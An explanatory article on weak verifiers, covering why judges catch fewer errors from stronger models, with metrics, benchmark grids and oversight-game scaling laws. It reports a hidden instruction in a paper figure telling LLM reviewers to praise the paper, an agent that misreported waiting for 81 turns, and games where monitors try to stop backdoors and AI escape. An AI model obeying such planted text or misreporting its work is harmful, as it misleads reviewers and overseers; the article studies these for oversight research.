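# Weak verifier failures: why a verifier weaker than the system it checks misses errors, and how benchmarks measure this

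## What a verifier does and what makes it weak

In AI research, a verifier is anything that looks at a task and a piece of work and decides whether to accept the work as right or reject it as wrong. The work might be an exam answer, a proof, a program or the record of a long task. The generator, which produces the work, is now usually a large language model, a system trained to produce text. A weak verifier is one that solves the task less well than the generator does. Weak verifiers are hard to avoid because only weaker models, copies of itself and people are available to check the most capable model. A miss occurs when a verifier accepts a wrong answer, and the main purpose of weak-verifier benchmarks is to count misses.

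Counting a verifier's mistakes requires knowing the correct answers, which people usually don't outside a test. Researchers therefore use problems with known answers and hide those answers from the verifier. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning problems. Each of fifteen models attempted every problem 64 times. The same models then judged samples of the responses, with four right and four wrong per problem where possible. Zhou, Xu and colleagues expect their findings to apply to any field where people can reliably define and check correctness, which excludes much of the work people most want checked.

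### Kinds of verifier

Most of the experiments use a judge, which is a language model that reads the problem and the proposed answer and returns a verdict. The judges in that study are "generative verifiers", which write out their reasoning before ending with "Correct" or "Incorrect". A reward model is similar but returns a number instead of an argument, so someone has to choose the score at which an answer passes. Step-by-step checkers score each line of a solution, so they can show where it goes wrong. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A proof checker, such as the one in the programming language Lean, checks each inference in a formal proof. People such as referees, code reviewers and teachers are also verifiers.

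The kind of verifier used depends on the job. Benchmark graders usually have the correct answer, so a simple program is often enough. Zhou and colleagues used one to compare mathematical answers, and added a language model to recover correct answers that the program had marked wrong. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) checked answers to puzzles with several valid solutions against the rules of each puzzle. Judges and reward models are used more where no reference answer exists, to pick the best of many candidates, while step-by-step checkers can guide a solution as the generator writes it. In training, the verifier's verdict becomes the model's reward. Test suites and proof checkers are also used in training, for code and formal mathematics.

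People have traditionally reviewed finished work, but some authors evidently expect reviewers to pass the job to a language model. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a preprint in which the research sleuth Nick Brown found an instruction hidden in a figure. The instruction, in tiny type the same color as the graph, told any language model that read it to review the paper favorably.

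### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose that a generator answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and a verifier then goes through the lot.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The acceptance rate is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, here 76 of 80, or 95%. Papers usually call it the true positive rate (TPR). The detection rate, or true negative rate (TNR), is the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects, here 8 of 20, or 40%. The other 12 wrong answers are misses (false positives), so the miss rate is 60%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, here 76 of 88, or about 86%.

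Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 84%, but a verifier that accepted every answer would score 80%. If the same verifier, with the same acceptance and detection rates, checked a better generator that gets 95 of 100 answers right, its overall accuracy would rise to about 92%, even though it would still accept three of every five wrong answers. This happens because overall accuracy weights the two rates by how often right and wrong answers occur, so with a good generator the detection rate has little effect. In practice, detection also tends to fall as generators get stronger, which makes overall accuracy even more misleading. Balanced accuracy avoids the weighting problem by taking the plain average of the acceptance and detection rates. It is 67.5% for the verifier in the table and 50% for the one that accepts everything.

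None of these figures says directly how much the checking helped. For that there is the verification gain, the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the generator's accuracy before checking: 86.4% minus 80%, or 6.4 percentage points. With *p* for the generator's accuracy, *a* for the acceptance rate and *m* for the miss rate,

gain = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*m*) − *p*

As long as the generator is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the gain is positive exactly when *a* is larger than *m*, which is the same as a balanced accuracy above 50%. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *a*/*m*. Here that is 0.95/0.60, which raises the odds from 4:1 to about 6.3:1. Because the miss rate is the denominator, small changes in it can matter a lot. If the verifier in the table accepted every right answer, its precision would rise only from 86.4% to 87.0%. If it instead cut its misses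 from 12 to 2, its precision would reach 97.4%.

Lu and colleagues arrive at the same quantity by imagining a generator that keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one. As the number of allowed attempts grows, the accuracy of the accepted answer approaches the verifier's precision, so the gain is the upper limit on the improvement this procedure can deliver. Across 144 pairings of twelve models, the predicted gain tracked the real improvement more closely with ten attempts per problem than with three.

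The gain can also make a verifier look better than it is. A verifier that accepted one right answer from the table and rejected the other 99 answers would have perfect precision and a gain of 20 points, but it would be useless to anyone who needed the other 79 right answers. If a verifier rejects every response to a problem, Zhou and colleagues fall back on the generator's unchecked accuracy.

### Three ways to be weak

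People call verifiers weak for at least three reasons, and the remedies differ. The main reason here is lack of ability, meaning that the verifier would solve fewer of the same problems than the generator does. Zhou and colleagues measure this by giving each judge the problems to solve and recording how often it gets them right. This weakness is relative to the model being checked, so the same judge can be strong compared with a small generator and weak compared with a large one. From here on, "weak" means weak in ability unless stated otherwise.

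A capable verifier can also miss errors because it sees too little. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, a language model that acts through software tools, working in a simulated company. Its task began with asking a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A verifier that read only those reports would find nothing wrong, however capable it was, even though the mistake is plain in the log.

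Access to the log is no guarantee, though. In 95 other failed runs, mostly by teams of agents, Wang and colleagues found that 72% already contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those no agent acted on it. (A language model did the annotation, so these percentages are themselves a judge's verdicts.)

A verifier can also be weak because it lacks time or computing power. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, describes being asked by the AI company Anthropic to look at 13 million lines of Lean code it had generated to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and the blogger declined to make any claim about the code until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A language model acting as a judge can also run out of room before reaching a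 verdict, which Zhou and colleagues scored as half an acceptance. More hardware or a longer allowance can fix this kind of weakness, but it is much less clear that either can make up for a lack of ability.

### Why checking looks easier than solving

A weak verifier can be useful because checking a solution often takes less skill than finding it. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 takes some trial and error, while checking that 89 times 97 gives 8,633 takes a minute with a pencil, and the gap widens quickly as the numbers get longer. Zhou and colleagues, who borrow the term "verification asymmetry" for this, add an example from optimization. Suppose someone claims that a $100 delivery plan is the cheapest possible. Searching through all the plans could take impractically long, but many such problems have a "dual certificate", a short calculation showing that every plan must cost at least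 $100. Similarly, someone who can't solve a Sudoku can still check a filled-in grid by looking for repeats in each row, column and box.

In each case the check is both short and complete. It takes far less work than the solution did, and passing it proves the solution correct. The advantage shrinks if either property is missing. A test suite is short, but a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. The logic puzzle 3SAT, one of the tasks that Lu and colleagues use, asks for a way to set a list of true-or-false variables so that every clause in a formula holds. A verifier can check a proposed setting by reading through the clauses once. If the answer is that no setting works, there is no known check that is comparably short for every formula.

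Length makes a written solution to a hard mathematics problem difficult to check. A verifier can check it completely by following every step, but that may take much of the understanding that went into writing it. The verifier must be satisfied with every step before accepting the solution, because a single bad one is enough to reject it. If the verifier's understanding falls slightly short, sound and unsound steps can look much alike. A question of fact may have no steps to follow, in which case checking the answer depends on already knowing it.

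Lu and colleagues tested models on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku to general knowledge, and found consistently higher gains on a group of mathematical and logical tasks. Models that were more accurate as solvers were generally also more accurate as verifiers, so checking may not be a separate skill from solving, even if it is easier.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 mathematicians had a lot of both kinds of checking to do. On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

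Nearly every human reader is a weak verifier of the model's results on open math problems, because the readers had not solved those problems. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Reading the results takes longer. One paper, on where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, is 199 pages long.

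By Xena's count, about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. If a proof is fully formalized, a sign error that breaks the argument stops the code from compiling, so no reader has to spot it. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, as one would expect, though three is a small sample.

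People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they care about. Xena illustrates the risk with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the two-line statement is false (take *a*, *b* and *c* all to be zero), but it still compiles. No proof of it would compile, which would reveal the mistake. A statement that is true but weaker than the advertised theorem is harder to catch, because it can be proved. In around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

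Some statements are much harder to compare than others. The formal statement of the result on the zeta function is nine lines long and uses a standard library's definition, so an expert can read it quickly. A much harder case is the formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom announced separately. Its statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. Xena's author thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the system managed to prove it.

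More than half of OpenAI's papers came without any code, so people have to check them by reading. Some of them depend on one another, as the withdrawn ones did, so a missed error in one paper can affect others. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspects more errors will be found. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from the withdrawals and revisions, because they reflect only the errors people caught and the total number of errors is unknown.

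## How detection falls as the checked model gets stronger

Zhou and colleagues varied the generator and the verifier separately on test problems where every wrong answer could be identified. They found that verifiers catch a much smaller share of a strong model's errors than of a weak model's.

### The fifteen-by-fifteen grid

The problems come from 12 benchmarks. Eight cover mathematics, ranging from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to AIME, an American high-school competition. MMLU-Pro supplies college-level knowledge questions, and ReClor, FOLIO and GPQA Diamond test reasoning in natural language. Fourteen of the fifteen models have downloadable weights and between 2 billion and 72 billion parameters, and come from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The other is OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each model both solves problems and checks solutions, which gives 225 pairings in each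 of the three subject areas.

The 64 attempts per problem give two measurements. A model's solving ability is its share of correct attempts, averaged over all the problems in an area. A problem's difficulty score is the share of correct attempts on that problem, averaged over the models. A higher score means an easier problem, so models get a problem scored 0.9 right nine times in ten, while a problem scored 0.1 is hard. The score depends on which models were tested, so a problem that counts as hard here may be routine for a model released in 2026.

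For each problem, each verifier judged eight responses from each generator, split evenly between right and wrong where possible. If a generator had produced only one right answer, the verifier judged that answer and seven wrong ones. Without this balancing, the test would have included very few wrong answers from the strongest generators and very few right answers from the weakest.

To compare detection rates across generators, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every generator had answered incorrectly at least once. For each problem, they gave the verifier one randomly chosen wrong answer from each generator. They repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results. They measured acceptance rates the same way, using right answers.

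In mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. In other words, its miss rate rose from 32% to 83%. Nearly all the verifiers show a decline of this kind, in all three subject areas. Acceptance rates move much less. They are mostly above 0.7 to begin with, and they approach 1 for the strongest generators. A verifier facing a strong generator therefore comes close to accepting everything. (Weak models' wrong solutions more often contain contradictions or slips in arithmetic, while strong models' wrong solutions tend to hang together.)

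Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same family and Llama-3.1-8B does not, so the drop from 0.68 to 0.17 may partly reflect a verifier accepting more mistakes from a model in its own family. Family can't explain the general pattern, though, because verifiers from other families show the decline too.

The pattern also held for a larger verifier, Qwen3-235B, and for two other prompts, one of which had the verifier solve the problem before judging. Two "thinking" versions of Qwen3, which write out long reasoning before they give a verdict, did somewhat better. Their detection rates fell from high to middling instead of to low.

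### What the fall does to the value of a check

Take one generator that gets 50% of its answers right and another that gets 80% right. Suppose that the verifier accepts 90% of right answers from both, and that its detection rate is 0.68 for the weaker generator and 0.17 for the stronger. Only the detection rates come from the grid; the other figures are made up for illustration. For every 100 answers:

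| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 45 | 72 |
| Right answers rejected | 5 | 8 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 34 | 3.4 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 | 16.6 |
| Accuracy before checking | 50% | 80% |
| Accuracy after checking | 74% | 81% |

Checking raises the weaker generator's score by 24 points and the stronger one's by about 1. The stronger generator makes 30 fewer errors, but the verifier misses about as many errors from one generator as from the other. Most of the stronger generator's answers that the verifier rejects are correct.

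The gain from checking falls from 24 points to 1 partly because the stronger generator makes fewer errors. It is already 80% right, so checking can add at most 20 points. If the detection rate had stayed at 0.68, the same check would have raised its accuracy from 80% to 92%, a gain of 12 points. By this calculation, about half of the drop comes from there being fewer errors to remove, and the other half from the errors being harder to catch. The split depends on which number changes first. Lowering the detection rate to 0.17 while keeping the weaker generator cuts the gain from 24 points to 2, which attributes nearly all of the drop to lower detection.

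Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, offer a measure that allows for the shrinking room. What they call the generation-verification gap is the verification gain, and their "relative" version divides it by the distance between the generator's accuracy and a perfect score. In the same symbols as the formula for the gain, this comes to

relative gain = *p*(*a* − *m*) / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*m*)

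If the acceptance rate *a* and the miss rate *m* stay fixed, the relative gain rises as the generator improves. A falling relative gain therefore indicates that the verifier has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the example, the gain falls from 48% to 6%.

Song and colleagues also ran a smaller grid, with models of different sizes from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. Each generator produced 128 answers per problem, and they kept the answers that the verifier scored well. The score was either the probability that the verifier gave to the word "Correct" or a mark out of ten that it gave after a written justification. The gain from this filtering rose with the size of the verifier (measured by the computing power spent on pretraining) when the generator was held fixed, and fell with the size of the generator when the verifier was held fixed. When a smaller model checked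 a larger one, the gain was not always positive.

Song and colleagues attribute the fall to errors that are harder to detect. The later grid fits that explanation, but the gains they reported for this comparison weren't adjusted for room for improvement, so some of the fall may occur because stronger models had less room to improve.

In the same study, models also checked their own answers to factual questions, which are about as hard to check as to answer, and to 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve. On the factual questions, checking gained less than one point for Qwen-2 models of every size up to 72 billion parameters. On Sudoku, the 72-billion-parameter model went from 9% to 26%, but the 7-billion-parameter model gained nothing. A small model can therefore fail to carry out a check even when the check is short and complete.

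In the larger grid, Zhou and colleagues found that gains peaked for generators of weak to medium strength. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before GPT-4o checked the answers and by 2.5 points afterward. Under the formula for the gain, a peak would occur even if detection never changed. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and misses 32% of wrong ones, the gain is largest for a generator that answers about 37% of problems correctly. Falling detection further reduces the gains of stronger generators.

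A better verifier didn't help much with the strongest generator's answers. GPT-4o and the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B both gave gains of at most 10 points, and the difference between them narrowed. Using the stronger model to check the weaker one worked better. On the same 181 problems, Qwen3-4B scored 93.8% alone and 95.4% after GPT-4o checked its answers, slightly above the 95.2% GPT-4o scored when it solved the problems itself. Checking used 193 GPT-4o tokens per answer, compared with 482 for solving.

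### Harder problems or better-hidden errors?

A strong model makes most of its mistakes on hard problems. If errors on hard problems are harder to spot regardless of which model makes them, a verifier would catch a smaller share of errors as generators improve, even if a strong model's mistakes were no subtler than a weak model's on the same problem.

The comparison uses only shared problems, and every generator contributes one wrong answer to each. The drop from 0.68 to 0.17 therefore can't have come from Qwen3-32B being tested on harder questions, and must reflect a difference in the wrong answers themselves.

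In ordinary use, strong generators fail on a harder mix of problems. The restriction removes the effect of that mix without measuring it, so it doesn't show how far detection falls in ordinary use. The best evidence on the effect comes from a separate analysis, in which Zhou and colleagues sorted all the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. Acceptance rates rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest. Detection rates showed no clear trend, which suggests that harder problems add little to the fall.

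However, the lack of a trend could hide effects that cancel out. Strong generators rarely fail on easy problems, so most wrong answers there come from weak generators, which should raise detection. On hard problems, detection may rise because verifiers often work out their own answer and compare. A verifier whose own answer is wrong will reject most answers, including wrong ones, and those rejections count as detection even though the verifier never found the mistake.

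The two thinking versions of Qwen3 did detect more errors on easier problems in all three subject areas. For verifiers like these, a harder mix of problems probably lowers detection on top of the fall that the grid shows.

Even the best generator in the grid sometimes got the shared problems wrong, so the 0.17 is weak evidence about the rest. A shared problem can also be harder for one generator than for another. Llama-3.1-8B might fail it nearly every time and Qwen3-32B only once in 64 attempts. Another analysis by Zhou and colleagues measures difficulty separately for each generator, so it compares errors on problems that each one solves about equally often. Detection by both GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B still fell as the generators got stronger. The problems in that comparison differ between generators, so neither analysis holds everything fixed, but if the fall weren't real, each analysis would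 need a different flaw to produce it.

Mistakes in the answer key can also inflate the miss rate for strong models. If a benchmark's official answer is wrong, a strong model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong, and a verifier that accepts that answer is counted as missing an error. A weak model is more likely to be actually wrong on the same problem. Wrong keys are probably more common among problems that every model fails at least once than in a benchmark as a whole. They could explain some of an 83% miss rate, but they would have to be very common to explain most of it.

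Few other experiments can separate these causes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares wrong work that a checker accepted in two settings, one with a small 1.5-billion-parameter generator and one with models from frontier laboratories. It explicitly does not attribute the difference to capability, because the pools of work, the judge's interaction with them and the stage of the experiment also differed between the settings.

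*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical paper that builds on the grid, treats the chance of a miss as a property of each error instead of a constant of the verifier. An average miss rate of 83% could mean that every error gets through about five times in six, or that about five errors in six get through every time, in which case repeating the same check would catch no more errors. Either way, the paper argues, one has to measure the miss rate on the generator's own errors, because a verifier can be excellent on random errors and poor on those.

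### When a better solver is a better verifier

The other half of the grid shows that a model's balanced accuracy as a verifier, averaged over all problems, rises almost linearly with its solving ability. Zhou and colleagues found three different patterns within this average, depending on how hard the problems are.

On hard problems (difficulty scores of 0.1 to 0.3), a verifier that is better at solving problems is only slightly better at checking answers. In mathematics, balanced accuracy rises with solving ability at first, then levels off around 0.65. In the other two areas it hardly rises. Among mathematics problems scoring 0.2 to 0.3, Qwen3-32B solves about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both reach a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to neither model solving such problems reliably enough for the stronger solver's advantage to show.

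On medium problems, those with scores of 0.4 to 0.5, models that solve more problems are also better verifiers, as expected, and the correlation is above 0.9. But models differ much less in verifying than in solving. Qwen3-32B solves about 80% of the mathematics problems in this band and has a balanced accuracy of 0.75 as a verifier, while a model that solves about half has a balanced accuracy of 0.7.

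On easy problems, verification improves steadily with solving ability until a model solves about 90% of them. Above that, tiny differences in solving ability go with large differences in verification. In the easiest band, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solve nearly everything, yet their verification scores differ by about 0.1. Solving scores this close to the maximum don't show which model will notice a subtle mistake, so the only way to choose a verifier is to test models on verification.

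On the hard natural-language problems, balanced accuracy was below 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. This can happen if a verifier solves the problem itself and accepts only answers that match its own. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer and accepts half of the wrong answers, if the generator picks the two wrong options equally often. Its balanced accuracy is then 0.25. With ten options, as in MMLU-Pro, it would reject eight out of nine wrong answers and score about 0.44, which is close to chance.

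Experiments with 2026 models mostly support the link between solving and detection, but the evidence for a link between overall performance and detection is more mixed. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level, which mathematicians had marked. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 73% of the invalid proofs and accepted 79% of the valid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 38% and accepted 96%. Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which repeated checks disagreed, so these rates are probably lower than on ordinary proofs.

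On 31 problems, eleven model settings could be compared on how well they wrote proofs and how well they judged them. A verdict earned credit only if both it and its reasons agreed with the experts'. Skill at proving had a rank correlation of 0.78 with detecting invalid proofs, −0.49 with accepting valid proofs, and only 0.21 with a score that combines the two rates. Stronger provers tended to reject more proofs, both valid and invalid. In the full benchmark, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about such things as conventional omissions.

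Two models that solve problems equally well can also detect errors at very different rates. Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each proved about half of the 31 problems, but their detection rates were 47% and 63%. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that small open models missed errors at a rate 13.3 points higher than frontier models did, while the two groups differed by only 1.1 points in how often they rejected sound proofs.

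### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to turn the effect of a capability gap into a formula. They treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", which does the checking, and a "Houdini", which tries to get something past it. Every model gets one rating as a Guard (*E_G*) and another as a Houdini (*E_H*), on the Elo scale that chess players use. The ratings give the probability of successful oversight:

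P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E_H* − *E_G*)/400))

With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time, and with a rating 400 points lower it wins one game in eleven, or 9%. To see how large the fall in the grid is on this scale, one can treat each wrong answer as a game that the verifier wins by rejecting it. Going from 0.68 to 0.17 is then a loss of about 400 points. (The conversion ignores rejected right answers, so a verifier that rejected everything would look unbeatable.)

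The next step links a model's rating in a game to its general capability *g*. For that, Engels and colleagues used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two models. They assume that a rating is flat at *E*₁ below some minimum capability *g*₁, climbs in a straight line, and goes flat again above *g*₂, where more capability no longer helps:

*E*(*g*) = *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁) for *g* between *g*₁ and *g*₂

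The slope *α* is the number of points in the game that one point of general capability buys. If the Guard's slope is steeper than the Houdini's, oversight gets easier when both sides improve together. The two slopes differed a good deal among the four games that they tested:

| Game | The Guard's task | As general capability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers identify the one hidden enemy among them | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
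| Debate | A judge picks the right side after two models argue | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a hidden flaw planted in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a simulation | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly do | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest rate at 51.7%, but a judge that picked sides at random would be right half the time, so this is almost no oversight.

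The estimates already assume the best available chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose that both slopes are 1 and that the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general capability. If the game favors Guards enough to make the two evenly matched in it, oversight succeeds 50% of the time with one step and 58% with two. If the Houdini is also 400 points ahead in the game, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one step and 6% with two. Chains therefore help only where the overseer already has an advantage over an opponent of equal capability.

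These percentages are much less certain than their decimal places suggest. The 14 models in the study had Arena scores from 1103 (Llama-3.2-3B) to 1377 (a version of ChatGPT-4o), a range of 274 points, so every estimate for a 400-point gap extends the fitted lines past the data. In addition, the Houdinis were models prompted to play that role.

Backdoor Code is the game most like ordinary verification, and its results partly conflict with the grid. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the Guard than those of weaker Houdinis. This may be because any author of a backdoor has to plant something odd in a sound program, whereas a natural error in a strong model's solution comes from the same reasoning as the rest of the solution.

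### Newer generators

All three studies of the capability gap used models that are now old. Song and colleagues used base models from 2023 and 2024. Engels and colleagues ran most of their games between February and April 2025, and the newest models in Zhou and colleagues' grid date from 2025. Nobody appears to have published a similar grid with 2026 models as both the verifiers and the models being checked.

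*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up on the generator side, although its seven generators are from 2024 and 2025. Three small judges saw each answer twice, first alone and then with the generator's explanation. Sorting the wrong answers by the judges' first verdict partly controls for difficulty. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the judges still rejected 84% of the wrong answers they had first rejected when the explanation came from OLMo2-7B, which was 56% accurate. When it came from DeepSeek-V3, which was 83% accurate, they rejected 28%. The judges could reason in a scratchpad before the first verdict but not before the second, which may explain some of the drop in rejections, though the same rule applied to every generator.

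The pattern has exceptions. Llama4-Maverick was 90% accurate on a set of competition mathematics problems, yet the judges rejected about four in five of its wrong answers. The most accurate models also give very few wrong answers to judge. Zhu and colleagues used 200 questions per benchmark, and Qwen3 was 98% accurate on the competition problems, so it gave only about four wrong answers.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) could separate the effect of hard questions from that of well-hidden errors. It crosses six models as generators and verifiers on five sets of questions about medical images, with 122,364 judgments, and its statistical model has separate terms for the question and the generator. However, it was designed to test whether models are lenient toward their own errors, not how detection changes with the generator's ability.

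Hard2Verify, a benchmark of frontier models' solutions to open-ended mathematics problems, shows a pattern similar to the grid's. Repeating the grid with 2026 models would require problems that the best of those models often get wrong but that have trustworthy official answers.

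## What happens inside the check

Most judges write out their reasoning, so researchers can read how a check went wrong. A typical judge reads the problem and the proposed answer. It often solves all or part of the problem itself and compares its result with the proposed one. It also checks the solution for visible faults, such as arithmetic mistakes or contradictions. Then it accepts or rejects the answer.

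A judge that checks an answer by solving the problem again fails if it gets the problem wrong or doesn't know a fact it needs. A judge that looks for faults in the answer fails if the error is consistent with everything that follows from it, if the evidence against the error is somewhere the judge can't see, or if there is more work than the judge can search.

Some prompts require the judge to attempt the problem. One in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) instructs the judge to write its own answer before judging the other answers. The standard prompt in Zhou and colleagues' grid asked the judges only to look for mistakes and inaccurate information, but they tended to work out an answer anyway.

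In one of the grid's problems, Paul and Jesse each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. Two is the only even prime, so the sum is even if both pick 2 or neither does, which gives 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then added them all up, including the one it had labeled odd, and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, identified the contradiction, calculated 13/18 and rejected the answer.

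GPT-4o made a subtler mistake on the same problem. It left out the case where both people pick 2, but its later steps followed correctly from there and gave 25/36. The same judge had solved the problem while checking Llama's work, but it didn't do so this time. It repeated the claim that both numbers must be odd and accepted the answer.

### A simple model of misses

A small piece of algebra helps to separate these failures. (It is an illustration, not a model that anyone has fitted to data.) Suppose that the judge solves the problem correctly during the check with probability *s*, and that it then always rejects a wrong answer. Otherwise it goes by how the solution looks, and accepts with probability *a*. Then

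miss rate = (1 − *s*)*a*

A judge can only miss an error on a problem that the generator got wrong, and those problems are usually harder than the rest. Suppose *a* is 0.8 and the judge solves 80% of the problems on a test, but only 30% of those the generator got wrong. It misses 56% of the errors, while a calculation from its overall score would give 16%. A judge can easily have both scores. If the generator gets 90 of 100 problems right, the judge might solve 77 of those 90 and 3 of the other 10.

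The model also predicts how much solving ability should help a judge. If *a* is the same for right and wrong answers, the acceptance rate is *s* + (1 − *s*)*a*, which is *s* higher than the miss rate, so balanced accuracy is (1 + *s*)/2. Qwen3-32B solves about 80% of the grid's medium-difficulty mathematics problems, so its balanced accuracy on them should be 0.9, but it is 0.75. For a judge that solves half of them, the predicted value is 0.75 and the actual value is 0.7. Both judges therefore benefit less from their solving ability than the model predicts, and the shortfall is larger for the better solver.

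The value of *s* alone also cannot explain why detection falls with stronger generators. On shared problems, Qwen2.5-72B's miss rate was about 2.6 times as high for Qwen3-32B's errors as for Llama-3.1-8B's. If *s* depends only on the judge and the problem, it is the same in both cases, so the whole difference must come from *a*. Alternatively, *s* may change too, because a judge reading a tidy solution follows along instead of working the problem out. The prime-number example seems to fit this second explanation.

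### When the judge's own solution is wrong

Zhou and colleagues sampled 5,000 correct answers at each level of difficulty and used GPT-4.1-mini to look for faulty solutions in GPT-4o's checks of them. GPT-4.1-mini first decided whether GPT-4o had worked out its own answer, even implicitly, and then whether that answer or the reasoning behind it contained a mistake. On hard problems, it found such a mistake in 39.1% of the checks that rejected a correct answer.

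In one of these problems, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random one back. The small model Qwen2.5-3B correctly gave the probability that the bags end up with the same contents as 1/3. GPT-4o, checking this answer, counted six balls for Bob to choose from and two that would make the bags match, but then gave the probability as 1/5 and rejected the answer.

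Rejections like this are common on hard problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites the grid study's rejection rates for right answers, which were 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. The faulty solutions don't explain all of these rejections, since GPT-4.1-mini found no such mistake in about 61% of the wrong rejections on hard problems.

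The analysis covers only right answers, so it explains false rejections but not misses. When the answer is wrong, a judge whose own solution is faulty can still give either verdict. It accepts the answer if it made the same mistake as the generator, and otherwise rejects it without having found the error. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests judges with deliberately incomplete records. It scores each finding by the judge's stated reason, because a judge can easily flag something for the wrong reason.

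### Questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how well language models judge answers to questions they can't answer themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, with full model answers, spending about an hour on each. Six language models answered these questions and 40 corrected ones on mathematics and reasoning from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. Three people marked each of the 1,200 responses, and the researchers dropped the 14% on which the markers reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then acted as judges, so the human marks showed whether each judge had answered a question correctly itself.

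The table gives the agreement between three of the judges and the human markers as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Each judge worked under three conditions: with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with a reference written by a person.

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
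| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
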